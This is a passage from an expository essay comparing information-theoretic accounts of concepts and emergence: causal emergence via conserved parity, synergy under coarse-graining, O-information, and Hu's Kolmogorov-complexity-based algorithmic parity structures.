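In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues call a feature of a system *causally emergent* if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts gives that information either. They proved that a system has such a feature exactly when its present state contains synergistic information about its future.

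Their model case is conserved parity. A string of bits changes at random at every step but keeps its parity with some fixed probability. If that probability is 99%, the present parity gives 0.92 bits of information about the next parity, while no single bit gives any information about what comes next. Parity is therefore emergent, even when compared with groups of all the bits but one. It predicts the future of the whole but not of any part, which they call *causal decoupling*.

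Requiring a feature to predict the future removes most of the clutter in Ruthenis's procedure, because in this model the full string's parity is the only subset parity that gives information about its own next value. The requirement also fits the earlier finding that conserved parity is redundant across time, although causal emergence treats single coins, rather than complete rows, as the parts.

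The two approaches give opposite answers on copies. If ten copies of a bit keep their common value 99% of the time, that value is a natural latent over the copies, but it isn't emergent, because any one copy predicts the future just as well. A theory of concepts based only on causal emergence would therefore miss the easiest abstractions. Its answers would also depend on how the system is divided into parts. For example, the energy of a gas can be estimated well from a large chunk of the gas but not from a single molecule.

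The definition depends on a measure of synergy, so the disputes about partial information decomposition apply to it too. Rosas and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty with a test that needs only ordinary mutual information. The test takes the mutual information between the feature and its own future, then subtracts the mutual information between each part and that future. A positive result establishes emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive because the subtraction counts redundant information repeatedly. For the ten copies, the result is −8.3 bits. The test also needs a candidate feature, so it can confirm that parity is emergent but can't discover parity.

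In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Thomas Varley and Erik Hoel (2022) found that merging elements into larger ones in small networks of on-off elements can raise the synergistic share of the information that the present gives about the future, even if the total stays the same. They argue that a small-scale description could therefore miss synergy that a larger-scale one captures.

A simple static example shows how merging variables can shift the balance from redundancy to synergy. If each of three parity bits is stored twice, the resulting six bits have a total correlation of 4 and a dual total correlation of 2, so the O-information is +2 and redundancy dominates. Merging each bit with its copy leaves the joint entropy at 2 bits but lowers the O-information to −1, so synergy dominates. The XOR relation was present before the merge, but the redundancy from the copies outweighed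 it in the O-information.

A redundancy-based theory carries out the merging step very well in this example, since each repeated bit is an exact natural latent over its two copies. But it leaves out the relation among the three latents. One could use redundancy to find the concepts and another part of the theory to find the laws that connect them. This would not help with raw parity bits that have no copies, and it would not determine which laws should have concepts of their own.

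### Parts that can be recovered from the rest

Another proposal models concepts on XOR. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats concepts as strings and calls a set of strings a *determination*, or an *algorithmic parity structure*, if a short program can recover any one of them from all the others. The simplest interesting example is three bits under a parity constraint.

The definition uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, so it applies to a single record of experience and doesn't need a probability distribution. "Recoverable" means that the program needed to recover something is negligibly short compared with the strings.

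Almost anything can take part in a determination. Hu proves that one can complete any list of strings by adding one more, whose length is the greatest amount of information that any string on the list has beyond the others. For ten unrelated strings of a thousand bits each, the XOR of all ten will do, and it is only a thousand bits long. The definition thus can't identify good concepts by itself, and Hu adds a measure of quality. If someone splits a record I into parts P₁ and P₂, the *excess information* is

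K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

The excess is high when the parts repeat each other or contain material that wasn't in the record. Suppose the record is a million random bits. Cutting it in half gives an excess of about zero. XOR-sharing it between two parts, as the owner of the two safes did, gives an excess of a million bits, because one part holds a million new random bits and the other holds the XOR of those bits with the record. Both splits count as determinations, but the cut scores much better on the measure of quality.

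The result is different when the XOR relation is already in the record. Suppose the record consists of two random strings, B and C, followed by their XOR, each a million bits long. A program can print all of it from 2 million bits. The record can then be split with no excess into B and C, B and the XOR, or C and the XOR. Condensation gave the same three-way tie for the three bits. Hu's theory offers a way to break the tie, because one agent can send another a short seed that indicates which part it means, and the other can reconstruct the concept from its own experience.

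Excess information also gives no reason to split the record, since putting all of it in one part and leaving the other empty has no excess either. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice Hu compares upper bounds from actual compression methods or statistical models and keeps the split with the smaller upper bound. Ordinary file compressors mainly exploit repeated passages and uneven frequencies. The record made of B, C and their XOR has neither, so they would store it in about 3 million bits, the same as for three unrelated strings.
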